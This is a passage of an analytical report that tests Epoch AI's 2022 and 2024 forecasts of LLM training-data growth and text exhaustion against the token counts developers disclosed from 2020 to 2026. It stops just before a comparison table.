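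D = 2.5 × 2^(t/15.8).

April 2026 is 42 months after the start of the curve. With a doubling time of 15.8 months, that is 2.66 doublings, or growth by a factor of 6.3, which takes the starting value of 2.5 trillion tokens to about 16 trillion. The table applies the same calculation to other dates and to both ends of the interval for the doubling time. Its last column starts the curve in September 2021 instead. All values are in trillions of tokens.

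| Date | Slowest (20.9 months) | Median (15.8 months) | Fastest (11.2 months) | Median, starting in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| April 2024 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| April 2025 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 16 | 16 |
| April 2026 | 10 | 16 | 34 | 28 |
| December 2026 | 13 | 22 | 55 | 40 |

The last column is included because the published exhaustion date does not fit a start in October 2022. A dataset of 2 trillion words would take 34 months to grow 4.5-fold to 9 trillion. The stock also grows during that time, so the dataset would not match it until late November 2025. That is outside even the published 90% interval, whose median is mid-2024.

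One likely explanation is that the paper's historical curve starts in September 2021, when Google published FLAN. It would then reach the stock of high-quality text in September 2024, close to the published date. An earlier start would also explain why the paper describes its two projections as very similar in the first years. For the beginning of 2025, the compute-based curve gives about 16 trillion tokens, while the historical curve gives 14 trillion if it starts in 2021 but only 8 trillion if it starts in October 2022. The earlier start does not explain everything, however, because it puts the exhaustion of low-quality text in 2034, two years later than the published median.

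The paper dates the 2 trillion words to October 2022, so the median column is the most direct reading of it. Starting in September 2021 makes every value about 1.8 times higher, a larger difference than most of the counting choices discussed earlier make. Starting from a different dataset can also make the values lower. If the curve started from the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, published in March 2022, it would reach 12 trillion tokens in April 2026 instead of 16 trillion.

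When the projection is limited by the stock of high-quality text, the curve flattens soon after it reaches that stock. At 4.5% growth a year, the limit rises from 11 trillion tokens in October 2022 to about 13 trillion in April 2026 and 13.5 trillion in December 2026. The uncapped curve is a better test of the growth rate, because the limit depends on a separate estimate of how much suitable text existed. A text dataset of 14 trillion distinct tokens in April 2026 would be above the median estimate of the stock but below the uncapped curve.

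## The 2024 projection and what it implied for later years

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens. The 2022 paper's median estimate of all the high-quality text in existence at that time was about 12 trillion tokens. Two days before the release, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) described a Stanford study that was making headlines for predicting that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. The study's leader told Quach that AI companies would not really feel the shortage before the end of the decade.

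A revision of the 2022 forecast, published on 6 June 2024 by the same six authors, again compared two curves of dataset growth with an estimate of the supply of text, but changed most of the numbers. The median year in which a single training run would use up the supply moved from 2024 to 2028.

### A faster historical curve

Villalobos and colleagues based the new historical curve on about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time and found a slope of 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Datasets therefore grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year and doubled every nine and a half months. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.27 to 0.48 OOM a year, or annual growth by a factor of 1.9 to 3.0.

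The 2022 paper's doubling time of 15.8 months came from data going back to 1990. Starting the fit in 2010 excluded two decades of slow growth, which probably explains much of the change in doubling time.

The curve starts at about 10 trillion tokens, which the authors describe as the typical size of the largest datasets in use. It is a round number. They list three models at roughly 4 trillion tokens each, DBRX at 12 trillion and Llama 3 at 15 trillion. With m as the number of months since June 2024, the projected size in trillions of tokens is

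D = 10 × 10^(0.38m/12).

April 2026 is 22 months after the start. The exponent is then 0.70 and the growth factor is 5.0, so the curve reaches 50 trillion tokens. The next table gives the same calculation for other dates, for both ends of the interval and for two other starting points, all in trillions of tokens:

| Date | Slowest (0.27 OOM) | Median (0.38 OOM) | Fastest (0.48 OOM) | Median, 10 trillion in January 2024 | Median, 15 trillion in June 2024 |
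|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| April 2025 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| April 2026 | 31 | 50 | 76 | 72 | 75 |
| December 2026 | 47 | 89 | 158 | 128 | 134 |

The last two columns are included because the paper gives no month for its figure of 10 trillion tokens, and because Llama 3's dataset was already 50% larger, at 15 trillion. The two alternatives give nearly the same results. A curve that starts at 10 trillion in January 2024 reaches 14 trillion by June, close to Llama 3's count, so either choice raises the later values by 40% to 50%. Dating Llama 3's 15 trillion to April 2024, when Meta released the model, would add another 16%.

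The slowest and fastest columns cover only the uncertainty in the growth rate. The 2024 projection also includes uncertainty in the starting size, so its full interval is wider than the one shown here.

The 2024 projection's median for April 2026 is about three times the 16 trillion tokens that the 2022 curve implies. The 2022 curve had reached only 6 trillion tokens by June 2024, so the 2024 projection's higher starting point accounts for a factor of 1.7, and its faster growth over the following 22 months accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

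### The compute-based curve

As in 2022, the authors expected limits on compute to slow the historical trend eventually, so their second curve converts a forecast of training compute into a dataset size at 20 tokens per parameter:

D = √(20C/6).

They estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose developers had not disclosed dataset sizes, each took around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The formula gives

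√(20 × 5 × 10²⁵ / 6) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³,

or 13 trillion tokens, which was their reason for thinking that 10 trillion was about right for the closed models as well. With a thousand times more compute, the dataset grows by the square root of a thousand, about 32:

√(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴.

This is roughly 400 trillion tokens, the size at which the paper's projection meets the supply of text in 2028.

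The values for the years in between depend on the compute forecast. The paper cites the same Epoch AI projection as the 2022 forecast did, with medians of 10^25.90 FLOP for 2025 and 10^28.67 FLOP for 2030. But that projection doesn't reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP until 2030, two years after the paper's crossing, so the authors probably used a modified version, as they seem to have done in 2022.

A simpler path fits the paper's date better. If compute starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 and quadruples every year, it reaches 5 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2028. The table shows both reconstructions beside the historical curve, in trillions of tokens. The column based on the published forecast places the 2025 and 2030 values at the start of those years and assumes steady growth between them.

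| Date | Published compute forecast | Compute quadrupling yearly from the end of 2023 | Historical curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | 31 | 21 |
| April 2026 | 36 | 61 | 50 |
| December 2026 | 55 | 97 | 89 |
| January 2030 | 395 | 826 | 1,300 |

According to the paper, the compute-based curve closely matches the historical one until around 2030 and then slows. The middle column fits that description better than the first, though neither is exact. Both reconstructions stay within a factor of 1.7 of the historical curve through 2026. The gap widens later because quadrupling compute only doubles the dataset, while the historical trend multiplies it by 2.4.

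### Weighting the two curves

The final forecast gives each curve a weight of one half. In the paper's notation, F is the probability that the largest dataset in a given year is no bigger than some size, and

F = ½(F_historical + F_compute).

The 2024 projection gives equal probability to two models of growth. The paper describes the historical projection as simpler, but notes that it seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute, and considers a mixture of the two a good representation of the uncertainty.

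The 2024 paper plots the mixture but doesn't list its yearly values. Because the mixture weights its two parts equally, its median lies between their medians. For April 2026, that range is 36 to 50 trillion tokens with the published compute forecast, or 50 to 61 trillion with the quadrupling path. For December 2026, the ranges are 55 to 89 trillion and 89 to 97 trillion.

The historical curve is at the edge of both ranges on both dates. At the end of 2026, it could be anywhere from about 10% below the combined forecast to about 60% above it. Since it also needs no guess about an unpublished compute forecast, it is the better one to compare with the token counts developers disclosed.

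### From high-quality text to an effective stock

The 2022 estimate of high-quality text started with books, scientific papers and code, then scaled up the total to account for web pages. The 2024 estimate instead started with the web itself, using a measurement of how much text Google had indexed.

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so "Will we run out of data?" estimated it from search results. The paper used 100 words spread across a range of frequencies and compared how common each was in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, with the number of results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 200 million results, the index should hold about 200 billion pages. The median over all the words was 250 billion pages, with an interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough, partly because the result counts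 came from Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Combining the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which draws each input from a range instead, gave a median of 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

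Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted this raw stock for quality. The RefinedWeb paper had shown that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than hand-picked collections, which undermined the old assumption that good data had to consist largely of books and papers. The RefinedWeb filters had removed about 30% of the web text. In another experiment, researchers got the best results after discarding half of the deduplicated text. From this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance.

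The other adjustment is for repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and Barak (2025), in the journal version of a study first released in 2023, trained 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same text left the loss almost as low as new text would have. With more passes, the value of the added compute eventually fell to zero. The 2024 forecast uses this study's estimate that repetition can make a dataset equivalent to 3 to 15 times as much new text, but lowers the upper end to 5 because reaching 15 would require a very inefficient run with far more passes than developers normally make.

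The result is what they call the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues, in their summary for Epoch AI's website, put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The geometric middle of each range roughly reproduces this figure:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion.

The 0.20 is the geometric mean of 10% and 40%, and the 3.2 is the geometric mean of 2 and 5, the summary's range for repetition. The paper's own range of 3 to 5 would give a stock of 395 trillion tokens instead of 320 trillion. The paper also projected that the amount of web text would grow by 0% to 10% a year. At 5%, a stock of 320 trillion tokens in 2024 becomes about 390 trillion in 2028, close to the 400 trillion at which the curves cross.

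The new estimate of the stock is about thirty times the old one of roughly 10 trillion tokens. The summary attributes a factor of five to the use of filtered web text and a factor of two to five to repetition, which multiply to only 10 to 25. The paper's own numbers imply a larger factor for web text, since a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, or ten times the old estimate before any repetition.

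The forecast's dataset sizes exclude repeats, but they are compared with a stock that counts repeated text several times. The 2028 crossing therefore makes sense only for tokens seen in training, including repeats. If datasets grew along the historical curve and developers used every passage once, they would need all 100 trillion tokens of good indexed text in early 2027.

The estimate also assumes that developers can collect everything Google has indexed. Common Crawl, the archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens of raw text. After the same two adjustments, about 80 trillion remain, and the historical curve reaches that amount in November 2026. A developer with its own web crawler would have more text available.

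Private text could add to the supply. The authors estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Including both would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. They thought developers were unlikely to use much of this text, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy and competing companies control different parts of it.

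### When the curves meet

The median projected year for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the version published in a machine-learning conference's proceedings that July, gives the same range.

The historical curve alone gives a similar date. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in June 2024, it reaches 400 trillion in the late summer of 2028. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion brings this forward by less than six months. Even a large error in the estimated stock has a limited effect on the date, because a dataset growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year grows tenfold in 2.6 years. On the median curve, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until early 2027 and a stock of 1,000 trillion until September 2029. For the stock to last until 2032, growth would also have to slow.

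All of this assumes that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter. The paper also considers overtraining, the use of a higher ratio to make the finished model cheaper to run. With N parameters, D training tokens and I tokens of output over the model's working life, the total compute is

6ND + 2NI.

A smaller N reduces both terms, and the developer can spend some of the saving on a larger D. The paper's analysis assumes that customers buy more when a model is better or cheaper, and the most profitable choice depended heavily on how strongly they respond. One set of assumptions led almost exactly to the Chinchilla ratio, another to about five times that ratio, and a third set to about a hundred times that ratio at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

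The paper considered fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, a reasonable choice. At a fixed level of compute, a higher ratio also means a smaller model, so the dataset grows only by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. That is a little more than a year's growth on the compute-based curve, so the paper brings the projected exhaustion of data forward by a year, to 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With that much compute, 100 tokens per parameter gives a dataset of 316 trillion tokens.

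Fivefold overtraining from 2025 raises the dataset size projected from the published compute forecast to 43 trillion tokens in April 2025, 81 trillion in April 2026 and about 124 trillion in December 2026. With hundredfold overtraining, the dataset is ten times larger than the Chinchilla rule requires, and the paper's projected exhaustion date moves to 2025. According to the paper, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was already at about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, but the largest models would probably be less overtrained because the practice costs more at that scale.

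Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the text. They could keep adding parameters while holding the dataset at 300 trillion tokens, which the researchers called undertraining. In the researchers' model, this delivers at most the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling, but needs a hundred to a thousand times more compute. They estimated that undertraining could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for three to six years. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, told Fortune (2024) that a shortage of data would be "a serious bottleneck" because developers could no longer scale up their models efficiently. The researchers were more hopeful about the longer run, and expected synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training to get around the limit.

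### Epoch AI's later estimates

Epoch AI revisited the supply of text in an August 2024 article on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030. It again estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens. This time it assumed that filtering would cut the stock to a fifth and that developers would train on the remaining text five times, which put the effective stock at 500 trillion tokens instead of the earlier 300 trillion. At the historical growth rate, datasets would take about seven months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach this limit in about five years if compute kept quadrupling annually.

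The article made a larger change by adding images and video. It assumed that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens. This added more than 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the text. With all uncertainties included, the total ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens. The upper end requires generous assumptions throughout, including 100 tokens per image or second of video, a doubling of the stock by 2030 and ten passes over the data.

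By September 2025, Epoch AI no longer considered data a likely limit for the decade. *AI in 2030* concluded that data overall was unlikely to run out by 2030, although human-written text might. It also cited several researchers' predictions that training would shift towards synthetic data after pre-training.

These later publications revised the estimate of supply, or its importance, but not the forecast of dataset growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its work on the subject, includes no new estimate of the text stock or of future dataset sizes among its entries from April to November 2026. The June 2024 curves therefore appear to be Epoch AI's most recent forecast of training dataset sizes by date.

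## The token counts developers disclosed, 2020 to 2026

The record below lists the token counts that developers published for their own models, which are needed to test the two projections. The highest is 45 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, and DeepSeek's count is the only later one in the record that exceeds 40 trillion.

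The table lists the main pre-training token counts in trillions, including repeats. An asterisk marks totals that include images or video. Parameter counts are in billions. For mixture-of-experts models, the number after the slash is the active parameter count. The last column quotes the developers.

| Model | Date | Tokens | Parameters | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | 175 | "300 billion tokens" |
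| Gopher | December 2021 | 0.3 | 280 | "300 billion tokens" |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 70 | "1.4 trillion tokens" |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 0.78 | 540 | "780 billion tokens" |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 1.4 | 65 | "1.4T tokens" |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2.0 | 70 | "2 trillion tokens" |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 2.0 | 67 | "2 trillion tokens" |
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 3.0 | 72 | "3 trillion tokens" |
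| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 70 | "15 trillion tokens" |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 8.1 | 236 / 21 | "8.1T tokens" |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 7 | 72 | "over 7 trillion tokens" |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | "15.6T text tokens" |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 72 | "up to 18 trillion tokens" |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 671 / 37 | "14.8 trillion diverse and high-quality tokens" |
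| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 | 27 | "14T tokens for Gemma 3 27B" |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40* | 109 / 17 | "~40T" |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 22* | 400 / 17 | "~22T" |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 235 / 22 | "36 trillion tokens" |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 1,000 / 32 | "15.5 trillion tokens" |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 23 | 355 / 32 | "23T tokens" |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 | 30 / 3.5 | "25 trillion text tokens" |
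| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5* | 1,000 / 32 | "approximately 15 trillion", added to Kimi K2's |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 744 / 40 | "28.5T tokens" |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 32 | 284 / 13 | "32T tokens" |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 1,600 / 49 | "33T tokens" |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | none | 2,800 / 104 | no count |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45* | 552 / 8 to 16 | "45T tokens of multimodal data" |

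Qualifiers in the last column limit how exactly the counts can be compared. Alibaba reported "over 7 trillion" tokens for Qwen2 and "up to 18 trillion" for Qwen2.5, so the dataset grew by a factor of at most 2.6 between the two. Meta's counts for Llama 4 are also approximate.

### OpenAI and Google

Developers in the GPT-3 era commonly trained models on around 300 billion tokens, as with GPT-3 and Gopher. Tsinghua University trained GLM-130B on over 400 billion tokens in 2022, half of them Chinese and half English. Even in 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained its whole Pythia series on 300 billion tokens from the Pile. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), every model in the series processed the same text in the same order.

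But some developers had already trained on many more tokens. Epoch AI's table lists 1 trillion tokens for mT5-XXL, a multilingual Google model from October 2020, and 1.5 trillion for ST-MoE, a Google mixture of experts from February 2022. ST-MoE needed about as much computation per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Dividing its listed compute of 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by six and then by 32 billion also gives 1.5 trillion, so the figure appears to be the number of tokens seen in training.

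Two other early entries in the table look higher but measure something else. LaMDA's 1.6 trillion is the size of a text collection that Google used only in part. The 1.9 trillion listed for M6-T, a 2021 Alibaba model, is probably a count of bytes, since the dataset for that series held 1.9 terabytes of images.

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens was unusually high for its compute budget, though not the highest count of its time. PaLM, which Google published a week later, still followed the older pattern of using compute to make models larger. It had almost eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla but a little over half as many training tokens. Google had probably settled PaLM's design well before DeepMind's paper came out, because a run of that size takes months to prepare and carry out.

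Google later reported token counts for Gemma, its family of open models. It trained the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens in 2024, and the Gemma 3 model of the same size on 14 trillion in 2025. It trained the smaller models in both generations on fewer tokens. For Gemma 3, it used 12 trillion for the 12-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion one and 2 trillion for the 1-billion one. A count given for "Gemma 3" without a model size can therefore be off by a factor of seven.

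### Meta

Meta's largest LLaMA model, described in a February 2023 paper, closely matched Chinchilla, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Meta reported 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 that July. Epoch AI's notes on the model list the same figure, but *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* lists 1.8 trillion.

The large jump came in April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3. Its main version had 70 billion parameters, as Llama 2's had, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, seven and a half times as many as Llama 2 had used nine months earlier. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which was almost six times larger and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

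The count then barely changed for the rest of the year. The model card for Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, again lists about 15 trillion tokens, with a pre-training data cutoff of December 2023. This suggests Meta had added little or no new text since the spring and had improved the model mainly in later stages of training.

With Llama 4, Meta more than doubled its highest disclosed token count. It reported more training tokens for Scout than for Maverick, although Scout has about a quarter as many total parameters.

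### Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen series shows the steadiest growth in the table. Its training dataset grew from 3 trillion tokens in November 2023 to 36 trillion in April 2025, a twelvefold increase in 17 months.

Epoch AI found the token count for Qwen1.5, released in February 2024, in a developer's reply to a question on GitHub. The developer gave it as 3 trillion, the same as for the first Qwen. The technical reports for the next two generations gave counts of over 7 trillion and up to 18 trillion, respectively.

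Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the full 36 trillion tokens, down to one with 0.6 billion parameters. Google did the opposite with Gemma. A pass over 36 trillion tokens takes about 1/37 as much compute for the smallest Qwen3 model as for the 235-billion-parameter version, which uses 22 billion parameters per token. A very large token count therefore does not by itself indicate a very large or expensive training run.

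Alibaba's specialised models sometimes used far less data than its general ones. Epoch AI's table lists 7.5 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from July 2025 with 480 billion parameters. The count for Qwen3 itself was the highest for text alone until DeepSeek's release in September 2026.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published a count for each main generation of its models. It began in late 2023 with 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, then used 8.1 trillion for V2 and 14.8 trillion for V3, both in 2024. Epoch AI leaves the count blank for V2.5, which combined V2 with a coding model, because DeepSeek appears to have done no further pre-training to merge them.

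DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3, and Hugging Face published an article about the new models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same day. The DeepSeek model card gives a training size of "more than 32T" tokens for both versions, Flash and Pro. The technical report, also titled *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), repeats this figure in its abstract but also gives separate figures of 32 trillion for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro. Pro has nearly six times as many total parameters as Flash, so DeepSeek, like Alibaba, used almost the same amount of text for models of very different sizes.

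The new corpus built on the one for V3. DeepSeek enlarged the multilingual part and collected more long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. It also filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates. The number of training tokens was still more than double V3's.

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September, holds the record, at 45 trillion tokens. The evidence for this number is good because the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the training schedule in tokens. The learning rate stayed constant until 28 trillion tokens, fell until 40 trillion and then stayed at its new level until 45 trillion. Each training step used 100.6 million tokens, which implies about 447,000 steps. DeepSeek trained the model from scratch, so the total includes no tokens from the V4 runs.

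It does include images. DeepSeek prepared text and multimodal material separately and then merged them, at a ratio of seven text-only tokens to one multimodal token. If that ratio held for the whole run, the text-only part comes to

45 trillion × 7/8 ≈ 39.4 trillion tokens,

and the multimodal part to about 5.6 trillion. Much of the multimodal part came from web pages and PDF documents that contain both pictures and writing. If at least a ninth of those tokens were text, the model saw more than 40 trillion text tokens altogether. That seems likely, but the technical report doesn't give the share.

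The 45 trillion also includes repeated material. Where the same document appeared in both collections, DeepSeek kept the multimodal version and used whichever planned number of passes was higher. The report does not give the total number of distinct tokens. The 45 trillion excludes the separate training of the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process. DeepSeek trained the encoder on about 47 billion pairs of images and text, and then on 236 billion tokens.

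V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its family, and DeepSeek said in September that a larger V4.1-Pro would follow. The two versions of V4 were trained on almost the same number of tokens, so V4.1-Pro's token count may not be much higher than V4.1-Flash's.

### Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI

Two other Chinese developers passed 28 trillion tokens in early 2026. One was Moonshot AI, whose total of 30.5 trillion for Kimi K2.5 includes the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for the original model. Most of the added tokens were probably text, because *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes mixing in visual data early in training and at a low ratio.

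Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University, worked on GLM-130B in 2022. It later trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as GLM-130B. For GLM-5, published in February 2026, the company increased the token count by 24%, to 28.5 trillion, and the total parameter count from 355 billion to 744 billion.

### NVIDIA and the smaller developers

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens of text in late 2025. The model activates only 3.5 billion parameters per token, but it was trained on more tokens than Kimi K2, which activates 32 billion. NVIDIA said the text included more than 3 trillion distinct tokens that were not in the Nemotron 2 collection.

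Developers with smaller budgets have used NVIDIA's data as well. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from a Korean developer, reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus came from the Nemotron collections. Counts from different developers can therefore cover much of the same text, so adding them up would not show how much text the industry has used. Motif's total is low partly because its tokenizer can fit several words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers the developer tested, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens.

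Among the smaller projects of 2026, another Korean model was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.5 trillion for each of two Japanese models, with enough detail to check the number. The dense model's first phase took 3 million steps to reach 6.3 trillion tokens, or 2.1 million per step. Its second phase used batches four times as large and added 4.2 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps. The other model, a mixture of experts, reached the same totals in a different number of steps.

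The most complete disclosure is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November. It gives distinct tokens and tokens seen for each kind of text, in trillions:

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens | Tokens seen | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.51 |
| Multilingual web | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.32 |
| Science and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.11 |
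| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 1.73 |

Beam's developers repeated code and scientific text more than twice on average but left almost a third of the multilingual web pages unused. Excluding the unused text, the model could have seen about 13.2 trillion distinct tokens, or 55% of the headline count. A count of 45 trillion would correspond to about 25 trillion distinct tokens if other developers repeat text at a similar rate, but few publish the numbers needed to test that.

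### Developers that stopped reporting

Several early leaders no longer publish token counts for their largest models. OpenAI gave none for GPT-4 in March 2023, less than three years after it had described GPT-3's training data source by source. Google gave none for PaLM 2 two months later, or for Gemini Ultra after that. From then on, it published counts only for its smaller Gemma models.

Public tables still list token counts for some of these models, but outsiders estimated them or got them from leaks. The most misleading is Epoch AI's entry of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That is more than three times the largest disclosed count, which is DeepSeek's. Dividing the model's listed compute by six times its roughly 5 billion active parameters gives about the same number, so the entry appears to be an estimate calculated from compute.

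Some developers released a model's weights, the values of its parameters, for anyone to download but did not disclose how many tokens they trained it on. The French company Mistral gave no count for its Mixtral models or Mistral Large 2, nor did xAI for Grok-1, Cohere for Command R+ or AI21 for Jamba 1.5 Large.

Moonshot AI also did not disclose a training token count for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model at its release. Its model card lists the number of layers, experts and attention heads and the vocabulary size, but no training tokens. The launch post refers only to "refined training and data recipes", a phrase that also appears in the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). A Chinese analysis of the model's pre-training, 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, notes that Moonshot also withheld the number and type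 of chips and the computing hours.

This gap matters more than most because K3's token count could plausibly be very high. K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2. But the Chinchilla rule alone would give only about 2 trillion tokens for 104 billion active parameters, so the model's size is weak evidence of how much data Moonshot used.

### The disclosed record over time

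The disclosed record is the largest token count that any developer had published by a given date. These are its main steps, in trillions of tokens seen, with an asterisk again marking totals that include images or video:

| Date | Model | Record |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | mT5-XXL | 1.0 |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 2.0 |
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | 3.5 |
| March 2024 | DBRX | 12 |
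| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40* |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45* |

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had little immediate effect on the record token count, which rose only from 1.5 trillion to 2 trillion over the next sixteen months. But it changed what developers considered normal for a large model, and by the end of 2023 counts of 2 trillion to 3.5 trillion were common. Qwen-72B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, 01.AI's Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion and Skywork-13B on 3.2 trillion.

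The record then had its steepest rise, more than quadrupling from 3.5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens between September 2023 and April 2024. Epoch AI's table lists two less well-documented models from that period, Amazon's Titan at 4 trillion and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain at 7 trillion. Including them would split the increase into smaller steps but not change its total. The record jumped again within a year, when Llama 4 Scout raised it from 18 trillion to about 40 trillion.

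Growth almost stopped after April 2025. The records Scout and Qwen3 set that month still stood when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, 17 months after Scout's count, is only about 12% higher. For text alone, the increase over Qwen3's 36 trillion is between 9% and 25%, because DeepSeek's text count could be anywhere from 39.4 trillion to 45 trillion, depending on how much of its multimodal part was text.

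Most developers used far fewer training tokens than the record throughout this period. In 2025, for instance, the Allen Institute for AI used about 6 trillion tokens each for OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3 32B. MiniMax used 12 trillion for MiniMax-01, Huawei 13 trillion for Pangu Ultra, LG 14 trillion for EXAONE 4.0 and Tencent 16 trillion for Hunyuan-TurboS. The median for these models and the seven from 2025 in the main table is 15.5 trillion, about 39% of Scout's 40 trillion. The record therefore depends heavily on the choices of one or two developers.

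The same dependence makes the 2026 figure a minimum. This report has no token counts for Qwen3.5 and later Qwen models, GLM-5.1 and its successors, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 4 or Mistral Large 4. A published total above 45 trillion for any of them would raise the record for late 2026, and one above 39.4 trillion could raise the text-only record.

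## Disclosed datasets set against the two projections

By December 2026, the largest token count that any developer had published was 45 trillion, about twice the value of the 2022 historical curve for that month and half the value of the 2024 one. The 2024 curve was too high under nearly every way of counting. The conclusion that the 2022 curve was too low was secure in 2025 but has weakened since.

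### What the ratio measures

The realized-to-forecast ratio is a disclosed token count divided by the projected dataset size for the same date. A ratio above 1 means the dataset was larger than projected.

These ratios need a logarithmic scale, on which equal factors are equal distances. On an ordinary scale, a ratio of 2 is one unit above 1 and a ratio of 0.5 is only half a unit below it, although both mean that the forecast was off by a factor of two. The ordinary mean is misleading for the same reason. For 2 and 0.5 it is 1.25, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1.

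The logarithm also turns a ratio into a lead or a delay. If R is the ratio and T is the curve's doubling time, datasets are ahead of the forecast by

T × log₂ R.

The 2022 curve doubles every 15.8 months, so a ratio of 2 means that datasets reached a given size about 16 months early. The 2024 curve doubles every 9.5 months, so a ratio of 0.5 means that they reached it 9.5 months late.

### The disclosed record against both curves

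The main test uses the disclosed record, meaning the largest training dataset that any developer had disclosed by each date. This matches both historical curves, which start from the largest datasets known when they were drawn, and it avoids having to choose a representative model for each date. The record is only a lower bound on the largest dataset used, and it depends on disclosures from one or two developers.

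Sizes are in trillions of tokens, and an asterisk marks totals that include images or video:

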